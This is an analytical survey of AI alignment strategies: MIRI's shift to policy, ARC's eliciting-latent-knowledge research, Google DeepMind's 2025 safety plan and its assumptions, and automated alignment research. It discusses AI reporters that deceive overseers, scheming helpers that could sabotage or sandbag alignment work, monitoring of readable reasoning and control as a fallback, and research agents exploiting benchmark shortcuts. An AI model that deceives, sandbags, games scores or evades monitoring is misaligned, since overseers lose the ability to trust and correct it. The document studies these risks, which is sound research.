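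Dewey's 10% also assumes that the theory matures. If mature theory would cut the risk by 10 points in the cases where it helps, a 10% chance of helping gives an expected reduction of 1 point. If the theory has only a 30% chance of maturing in time, the expected reduction falls to 0.3 points, well below the 2 points assumed for foundational work in the earlier example. Dewey still wanted the research to continue at roughly its existing scale, because few other people were doing it and more work would show whether he was wrong.

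### MIRI puts policy first

MIRI had already begun to change direction. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans.

In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. Its first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The update gave two main reasons:

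- MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI would need few new ideas.
- Politicians and the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum at which the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

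MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One person at MIRI dissented in the update, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run and could supply the evidence and safety standards that regulators needed.

MIRI had concluded that work on agent foundations was too slow, though it didn't claim to have found a flaw in it. It said it was pessimistic that alignment research would produce results unless policy gave the field more time. In the terms of Assumption-Based Planning, a halt is a shaping action, since it is meant to make the theorists' assumption that they have enough time come true.

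In a later discussion with donors, a MIRI employee speaking for himself called the agent foundations work a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. He thought the later research push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. He also said MIRI seemed fairly well calibrated in estimating a project's chance of success, but he did not list estimates and outcomes.

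### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. He had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). In 2016 he argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works.

Christiano thought it had become plausible, though not certain, that AGI would be prosaic, and that this case deserved priority partly because researchers could already study it. People who want to wait until advanced AI exists assume that its arrival will supply some missing insight. But if developers reach AGI with methods they already have, its arrival will bring details and experimental data without changing the basic alignment problem. Christiano thought that having the AI available might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't give them an approach if they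 had none. It is therefore worrying if they can't do useful work on the prosaic case now.

Christiano was also more optimistic than MIRI. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did, and that he saw several ways things could still turn out well after something had gone wrong. He thought MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them.

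His assumption has held up well so far. Ten years later, the most capable systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score. Research on neural networks has therefore been relevant to the most capable systems for the past decade, though their design could still change.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC combined this fairly ordinary assumption with a demanding method. Many networks can score equally well in training, and nobody can choose which one gradient descent will find. ARC therefore looks for training methods that would work even if gradient descent found the least convenient of these networks.

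In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied the method to a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. In one sequence, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks perfect. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, because it had to model the theft to predict the video, but the people watching can't tell.

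The obvious remedy is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal calculations. People can grade its answers in all the cases they understand, but two very different reporters would get perfect scores. One translates the predictor's conclusions into plain language. The other calculates what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and people can't grade those cases correctly.

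ARC approaches these problems as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a plausible way that this training could still produce the second reporter. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to change the proposal or drop it.

| Builder's proposal | Why it might work | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Favour simpler reporters | Simulating a person seems complicated | The predictor's concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated still |
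| Favour reporters that need less computation | A translator can look up the answer, while a simulator has to reason like a person | If the predictor is vast, finding and translating the answer may take longer than simulating a person |
| Give people AI assistants, so that they can mark harder cases | The training then covers more kinds of deception | Some tricks may be too complex for people to understand even with help |

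The breaker doesn't have to show that a counterexample is likely. Like Worley's rule, the game accepts false negatives to avoid false positives, and it may well reject methods that would work on real networks, where the simplest reporter may usually be the honest one. ARC accepts this partly because a theorist can test an idea in an afternoon without building anything. This speed also partly answers the complaint that theorists work for years without feedback. But the feedback shows only that a proposal has failed, and a proposal may survive just because the breaker didn't think of the right counterexample.

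In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. None of the 197 proposals it received solved the problem, but it awarded 32 prizes, mostly for ideas that needed a new counterexample to refute them.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since moved to the related question of why a network behaves as it does. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because one is in front of it. If researchers had an exact explanation of the predictor's normal behaviour, they could check whether it also accounted for each new prediction. They could then flag a video that showed a diamond for some other reason, even without knowing what that reason was.

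This plan requires that such explanations exist. In February 2025 ARC published a conjecture that isolates this assumption. The conjecture can be illustrated with a circuit that shuffles strings of 30 binary digits, so that every input gives a different output. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. It would be an extremely unlikely coincidence if none did, unless the circuit's structure prevented it.

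ARC conjectures that there is always a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there should be a fast program that accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such cases, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some behaviour has no explanation that anyone could check, and trained networks might behave in such ways too. Nobody is likely to disprove it soon, because a disproof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. A proof wouldn't be enough for ARC, because it could show that explanations exist without showing how to find them.

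By late 2025 ARC had a more practical target. Researchers normally estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs. ARC wants to make the estimate from the network's internal structure, at least as accurately and with no more computation. The choice of method matters most for rare failures. If a network behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding such an input.

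ARC made most of its progress on networks with random parameters, and trained networks are harder. In January 2026 it published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each and invited other researchers to explain them. ARC could explain only the smallest well. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A general method could work on networks of any size, but ARC doesn't have one yet.

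ARC's team for testing dangerous abilities became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jacob Hilton now leads ARC's theoretical work.

### Whether there is time for theory

Both programmes need to produce something usable before dangerous systems arrive, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one person's forecast of 52.

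In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave similar dates, August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expects AGI much later, in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

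Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts give a median estimate of 80% that most of them will agree it has arrived by then. That implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. However, the institute thinks its median expert has been underestimating progress.

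A theoretical programme that starts in 2027 and plans to take ten years would finish about four years after the Metaculus date for general AI. If it took sixteen years, as the students' overruns suggest, it would finish around 2043, more than ten years after that date. Even with the overrun, it would still finish before the experts' date. A planner who gives each forecast equal weight should therefore count about half the value that the theory would have if it were sure to finish in time. In the earlier example, this cuts foundational work from 2 points to 1, and the focused plan's break-even probability from 20% to 10%.

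The deadline for theoretical research could fall before or after the arrival of AGI. It could be earlier because developers need time to apply a theory, or later because the first general systems may not be dangerous, or may be able to do some of the theory themselves. Short forecasts still weaken one of Christiano's reasons for optimism. According to AI Impacts, he thought AI safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy, partly because many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. A problem that takes 50 years to solve fits that description, but under any of these forecasts the solution would come too late.

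### Transfer, adoption and faster AI

Dewey's doubt about transfer looks stronger now than in 2017, at least for logical uncertainty, and one agent foundations researcher has largely conceded the point. MIRI once expected AI to improve itself by rewriting code it understood. Such a program would have to trust a successor whose calculations it had specified but couldn't run in advance, and a theory of logical uncertainty would help with that. A system built on deep learning would more likely train a successor. Predicting what the new network will do is much like doing neuroscience with limited measurements. People learn about the network's behaviour by experiment, even though it is technically a mathematical fact.

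The same researcher still considers agent foundations essential. Engineering methods haven't made even current models reliable, and deep learning lets developers succeed without understanding why their systems work. He thinks some of the old problems remain but have become harder to see. He wants theorists to explain how to combine learned components safely, and doesn't think they should solve decision theory first.

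ARC's research is easier to apply to real systems because it is about neural networks from the start. The remaining problem is how much computation its methods need. If explaining a network took a hundred times as much computation as training it, a developer in a race would probably go without the explanation, so ARC looks for methods that add little computation to training. Logical induction is harder to apply, and its inventors never meant anyone to run it. They hoped that designers would compare practical systems with it, as designers already do with ideal statistical reasoning, but this requires developers who want that kind of assurance and are willing to wait for it.

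Theory could also make AI more capable. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on their problems might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, though they expected a larger benefit for aligned ones. MIRI later kept much of its research private for fear of speeding up AI, which also kept outsiders from finding its mistakes. Both the danger and the hoped-for benefit depend on the theory being useful for building real AI systems. Logical induction has done little to make AI safer and seems to have done little to speed it up, probably because it has not been useful in this way.

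### Who still works on agent foundations

MIRI's agent foundations team left the institute in 2024, but research continues in small groups and at one large company. Much of the recent work is about when two minds must have matching concepts, which is close to ARC's problem of translating what an AI knows. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell considered two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They proved that one agent's variable is guaranteed to have a translation in the other's terms if, roughly, it accounts for everything the observations have in common and can be worked out even if any one observation is missing. For example, many rolls of a loaded die reveal its bias, and losing one roll makes little difference. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. Sam Eisenstat, formerly at MIRI, has developed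 a related theory called condensation, about how agents organise information into concepts.

Vanessa Kosoy leads a programme on agents that learn in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Her agents consider a set of possible probabilities and choose the action with the best worst-case expected result, an approach related to the maximin rule. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved limits on the regret of such agents.

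In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result of the kind MIRI hoped for, one that applies to agents of any design. They showed that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered by observing the agent's choices. The better the agent performs, and the longer the tasks it can handle, the more accurate the recovered model must be. The proof assumes a simple environment that the agent can observe completely, so it doesn't yet show how to read the world model of a real AI system.

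## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan and its stated assumptions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, employs theorists such as Richens, but its main safety plan relies on practical methods for the kind of AI it already builds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan. Theory could provide more general guarantees but may not be ready in time, so the plan uses practical methods that will be ready sooner, though with some flaws. This choice depends on assumptions about how AI will develop, which the paper lists and defends.

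The plan aims to prevent significant harm to humanity, whether from people misusing AI or from misaligned AI systems. To guard against misalignment, developers try to train a system that pursues the goals they intend. They also monitor the system and restrict what it can do, in case the training fails. Many of the methods still need research, and Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described the plan as a starting point for conversation, not a set of instructions.

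### The assumptions and the evidence for them

| Assumption | Main evidence | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using the current paradigm | More computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress and can plausibly keep growing until 2030 | Leaves out AI that doesn't rely on learning and search |
| AI has no human ceiling | AI already beats the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | Adds AI help for human overseers |
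| Timelines are uncertain | Forecasts vary widely, and some are short | Leaves out theory that may take many years |
| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models allow runaway growth once AI does research | Adds AI help with safety research |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Large jumps are rare in other technologies and on broad AI benchmarks | Leaves out abilities that nobody can yet foresee |

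Google DeepMind's plan depends most on its assumptions about the paradigm and continuity. Being wrong about the others would be less risky. If AI stopped at human level, or never sped up its own development, the company would have prepared for a danger that didn't arrive. If AGI turned out to be many decades away, the company would have done too little theoretical work but would have time to correct this.

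Shah and colleagues also mention an assumption that the plan depends on but that isn't among the five, which is that dangerous abilities will first appear in leading models built by centralised developers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, counts it as a sixth. If dangerous abilities came from combining many simple components instead, safeguards on any one component would achieve little, because an attacker could build a copy of it without the safeguards.

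The paradigm assumption could fail in two ways. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of the plan's research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also go away. If a different paradigm replaced it, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They think both are unlikely in the near term. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and a study they cite found that a run in 2030 could plausibly use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's.

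They also define the paradigm loosely. In *45*, a podcast episode, Filan (2025) interviewed Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to the paper's section on assumptions. Albanie said that replacing the transformer, the network design behind current language models, would not break the assumption. He said that copying human brains into computers would, but he found it hard to think of a more likely example. Filan pointed out that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer research directions.

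The plan excludes foundational research because of its assumption about timelines. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put into practice at short notice. They still consider agent foundations and mathematical verification worth funding as longer-term bets. thezvi accepts that Google doesn't have to do everything but thinks it would be a major mistake if nobody did the long-term work, and doubts that universities will.

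For acceleration, Shah and colleagues use a growth model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. In computer chess, which has the best data, the estimated ratio of λ to β is 0.83, so progress would slow down. But the standard error is 0.15, which puts the critical value of 1 only slightly more than one standard error away. In the other fields studied, the median estimates are above 1 but not significantly so. The model also ignores the computation that experiments need. This is enough to call acceleration plausible, and the plan requires no more than that.

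### What approximate continuity means

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computation, data and research effort increase gradually. They can then test their methods on each generation of models and prepare only for abilities that might appear within the next few steps. This lets them postpone work on superintelligence, on systems that edit their own internal numbers, and on "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns during use.

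The plan can tolerate some sudden improvements in AI capabilities, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. The plan gives no numerical limit for how frequent or general the jumps may be. thezvi, who doesn't consider continuity a safe assumption, complains that this makes it unclear how heavily the plan relies on continuity.

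Part of the evidence comes from other technologies. When thousands of people work on improving something, the problem splits into many parts, and a breakthrough in one part usually improves the whole only a little. Katja Grace and colleagues searched the historical record and found several cases in which a technology made more than a century's progress at once, at least on one measure. But Grace concluded that the chance of such a jump in AI was relatively low.

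Performance on broad AI benchmarks has also been fairly predictable. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average score to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computation. In another, extrapolations over a tenfold increase in computation were off by up to 20 points, a wide margin for a plan that depends on anticipating new abilities.

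Scores on single tasks jump more often, although they rarely rise by more than 50 points at once. Some of these jumps come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, its score on the task rises from 11% to 60%. Anyone measuring the individual steps would have seen gradual improvement. Shah and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully justify the assumption, because people ultimately care whether a model can do the whole task, and that applies to harmful tasks too.

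Google DeepMind considers threshold effects the best argument for future jumps in AI capabilities. For example, a model might become coherent enough in its reasoning to gain many abilities at once. Google DeepMind replies that other technologies have thresholds too, yet large jumps are still rare. thezvi is less reassured, because an AI system's abilities could improve smoothly and still have sudden effects on the world once it could carry out some dangerous strategy for the first time.

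The assumption does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. If AI systems do more and more of the research, capabilities could rise smoothly with research effort and still increase sharply within weeks. For example, if the first doubling of research effort took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the eighth would take about three days. Filan asked how people could keep testing and correcting their methods at that speed. Albanie answered that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that progress would have to stop if the company couldn't be confident enough to continue. If progress is fast enough, the plan therefore also assumes that someone will notice the problem and stop.

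### Eight conditions

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls this the best plan he knows of from a leading AI company. But he counts eight conditions that it needs:

1. AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. When stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to develop safeguards.
3. Somebody can determine which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities if a model has them.
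5. Developers can align the AI that will help with alignment, or can easily spot its misalignment, or don't need it to be aligned.
6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's existence.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Dickens drafted the critique soon after the plan appeared and published it in June 2026, noting that he wasn't sure how companies' plans had changed in between. He argues that the plan fails if any of the eight conditions fails, and that all eight are much less likely to hold together than any one is alone.

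If the eight conditions are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 43% (0.9⁸). If each is 80% likely, the chance is 17%. In the earlier invented example, where the break-even probability is 20%, a planner would choose the focused plan at 43% and foundational research at 17%. The decision therefore depends on a ten-point difference in each estimate, which few people could defend with evidence.

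But the conditions probably aren't independent. With eight conditions at 90% each, the joint probability can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each condition would fail in ten. If all eight fail in the same ten futures, the plan still works in the other 90. If no two ever fail in the same future, a condition fails in 80 futures and the plan works in only 20. At 80% each, the range is zero to 80%.

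Several of Dickens's conditions seem likely to fail together. A large jump in capability could leave too little time for safeguards and produce abilities that existing tests miss. If each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 43%. If each still has a 90% chance overall, but there is a 5% chance of a single event that breaks all eight and they otherwise fail independently, the joint chance is 62%. Multiplying eight cautious guesses can also give too low an answer, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

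### Whether the plan needs all eight

Dickens notes that the condition about aligning the AI helper can be met in three ways. If each has a 50% chance of working and they are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. But they may well fail together, because a system that deceives people skilfully is misaligned, hard to catch and hard to supervise. Shah and colleagues say that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes it possible for AI to align its successors. Containing a misaligned system may prevent severe harm, but the system could still sabotage its alignment research or put little effort into it. The three ways are therefore better substitutes for one another in avoiding disaster than in getting the research done.

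Other conditions are stricter than necessary. Google doesn't need to know exactly which level of capability is dangerous if it sets its threshold low, because that would only lead to some unneeded precautions. A test can miss an ability without causing a disaster if monitoring later catches somebody using it. If Google really would stop when it ran out of time, a shortage of time would prevent it from finishing the plan but would not by itself make its AI dangerous, though another company might continue.

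Dickens's last four conditions concern AI that does alignment research. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do most safety work eventually, but if development stays slow, they may have time to replace the plan before they rely on AI for this work. Suppose rapid acceleration has a 50% chance, and the plan needs the last four conditions only if it happens. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, the plan has a 66% chance of working without rapid acceleration and a 43% chance with it, or about 54% overall.

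The list may also be incomplete. Dickens says there are many more conditions, and he leaves out the assumption about centralised development. Shah and colleagues add that other leading developers must adopt similar protections against misuse, because attackers can otherwise switch to a less protected system. The count of eight is therefore only a rough guide to how fragile the plan is. The list is more useful for finding conditions that Google could make easier to meet.

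### Steady and sudden progress in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The highest score on the index has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Progress on single benchmarks has sometimes been much less steady. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported the best score when the benchmark was released in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and a much higher score in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026).

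| Model | Released | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 30% |

Both measures can be right. Suppose a model's chance of solving a benchmark's tasks follows an S-shaped curve as its general ability rises. On one such curve, a model 8 index points below the benchmark's difficulty solves 2% of the tasks, a model at that difficulty solves half, and a model 8 points above it solves 98%. If general ability rises steadily by 14 points a year, the score would go from 2% to 98% in about 14 months. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was faster than this, since a model that starts at 0.5% and gains 7 index points on the same curve reaches about 13%, not 30%. But the index values are uncertain, and a true gap of about 9 points between the two models would explain the rise.

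The uncertainty also limits what the index can detect. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June 2026, is more than 6 points wide, equal to over five months of progress at the current rate. The straight line also begins just after a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two separate trends described the index best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by faster progress. The first reasoning model scored nearly 7 points more than the best model of three months earlier, while ordinary models were gaining about 6 points a year.

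It is hard to tell whether that jump is evidence against the continuity assumption. Reasoning models also used more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so some of the inputs had changed. The index plots capability against time, but the assumption is about capability relative to computation, data and research effort, which companies often don't publish. A steady line is reassuring if those inputs also grew steadily, but it is little evidence of what would happen if AI took over most of the research.

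The index also does not measure danger directly. Epoch found acceleration mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up similarly. An average can also change smoothly while one dangerous ability improves suddenly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. This suggests that AI is finding vulnerabilities on a large scale, although the number of disclosures also depends on how many people use a model to look for them.

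ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability either, but it is relevant to one risk that the plan postpones. Shah and colleagues put off work on goal drift partly because AI was poor at learning new concepts during use, and they named an earlier version of ARC-AGI as a test of this ability. They said it was important to keep monitoring the ability so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible. In Assumption-Based Planning, this is a signpost, and the new scores are a good reason to revisit the risk. The scores aren't conclusive, since Epoch reported in July 2026 that AI systems still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

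A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. Shah and colleagues warn that improving this software could produce larger jumps in capability than scaling studies suggest, because many of those studies keep it fixed. They think the worst case would be an outsider finding a technique that suddenly made a released model much more capable, because users would get access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

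The evidence so far supports continuity more strongly for general ability than for any single skill. To test the assumption more directly, researchers would need to measure dangerous abilities often and compare them with the inputs that produced them. They would also need results from a period in which AI does most of the research.

### Changes since 2025

Google DeepMind has kept the plan but changed some of its priorities. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call the 2025 paper the best account of their team's overall vision, and they don't withdraw any of the five assumptions. The team used to avoid working on the alignment of Google's current models because those models seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks they are probably similar enough to the models that will greatly accelerate AI research that the methods will carry over. It also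 wants to be prepared in case near-future models start driving that research themselves. This change makes the plan more useful if timelines are short, but it also makes the plan depend more on continuity between present and future models.

The company has added signposts as well. Shah and Farquhar say their team helped develop the method behind Epoch's index mainly to get an indicator of accelerating progress. Google DeepMind's internal rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, also define capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the case for the model's safety. In 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026 it added lower capability levels in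 some areas to help it notice less extreme risks sooner.

Google DeepMind has said less about what it would do if its continuity assumption failed. Shah and colleagues think emergency work could deal with an occasional surprise but would take too many resources as a general strategy. thezvi wants at least a rough plan for a huge jump in the middle of an experiment. Somebody has to decide beforehand who can raise the alarm and what happens next, because there will be strong pressure not to raise it. A review before deployment could come too late if the jump happens during training.

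Much of Google DeepMind's monitoring relies on models reasoning in text that people can read. The company doesn't list this as an assumption, and future designs may not reason this way, but it has prepared for that possibility better than for a large jump in capability, which it lists as something it assumes won't happen. If models stop reasoning in readable text, Shah and Farquhar expect their team to rely on the second line of defence, for which it has published a roadmap. Their summary describes no comparable fallback for a large jump in capability.

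## Using AI systems to do alignment research

Google DeepMind expects AI to do most of its safety work eventually, and other developers have built alignment plans around the same idea. They plan to build an AI system good enough to do alignment research and safe enough to trust with it, then have it work on the harder problem of aligning systems far more capable than people.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems might take over alignment research. Developers first build AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They use these agents to gather evidence that the next generation is safe, then use that generation to do the same for the one after. Each generation does more of the research. Once the agents are better than people at every relevant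 task, they take over the main responsibility for it.

Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that aligning an AI researcher of top human ability should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align the AI researcher and then use its help. Automating alignment research is therefore possible whenever the unaided approach is, and perhaps also when it isn't. But it could still be the worse choice if building the AI researcher speeds up dangerous AI, or if people trust an AI researcher they shouldn't.

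The plan has at least four load-bearing assumptions:

- The helper is safe at the level of ability where it becomes useful.
- People can check its work more easily than they could do it.
- Developers give it enough computing power.
- There is time to use its results before more dangerous systems arrive.

Dickens's eight conditions for Google DeepMind's plan include versions of most of these.

### The Superalignment team

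OpenAI publicly adopted the plan in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

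In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview about the superalignment plan, Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. He expected the industry to automate ordinary engineering anyway, but his team would have to automate deciding which experiments to run and what to do next. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people limits the speed-up. If people still have to do 1% of the work on each project, they can complete at most 100 times as many projects, compared with five times as many if they have to do 20%.

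Leike also thought automation would favour alignment, since far fewer people worked on it than on making AI more capable. This is true if both fields get similar numbers of AI workers. But if automation multiplies each field's output by ten, the ratio between them doesn't change. The number of AI workers a field gets depends on its computing power, so the argument relies on the third assumption.

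That assumption failed within a year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. One said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond, but Leike had said publicly that his team sometimes struggled for computing power.

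OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so even if it had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's compute might soon have become small. If OpenAI's total compute had grown fourfold a year, that fifth would have been 1.25% of the total two years later. OpenAI later disbanded the team, which is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises of this kind, but little evidence about whether the team's plan would work with the promised resources.

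### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team's best-known experiment concerned supervision. Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise an AI system much smarter than they are, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, then trained a much larger one on the small model's imperfect answers. They measured how far the larger model, the student, improved on its teacher:

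performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If a teacher model scores 60%, a student model trained on the teacher's answers scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct answers would score 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, simple training on the teacher's answers recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Changing the training to encourage the student to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Simple training recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to real alignment training.

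The result gives some hope that imperfect supervision can be enough, which would make the second assumption less demanding. But GPT-4 wasn't trying to exploit its teacher's mistakes, and a more capable system might learn to imitate human errors more accurately than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

In 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, and several colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, far more than the two people.

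The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method they found failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so a method could do well by choosing that answer, without learning anything from the weak teacher.

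The agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a program that held the answer key. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can do research when checking is automatic, but people supervising a superintelligence would have no answer key.

### Work that a test can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes applying it to a small model, and get a score.

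A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't neglect any benchmark.

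For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They were partial, though. In two later runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents found a better method for all seven failures for which people had ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also probably too high, because it was the best of about 150 scored attempts and the top score is likely to be partly luck.

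This is better evidence than the weak-to-strong experiment that AI can help with practical alignment work. But the researchers chose failures that are easy to measure, so the second assumption was true by design. They also didn't test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.

### Work that no test can score

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

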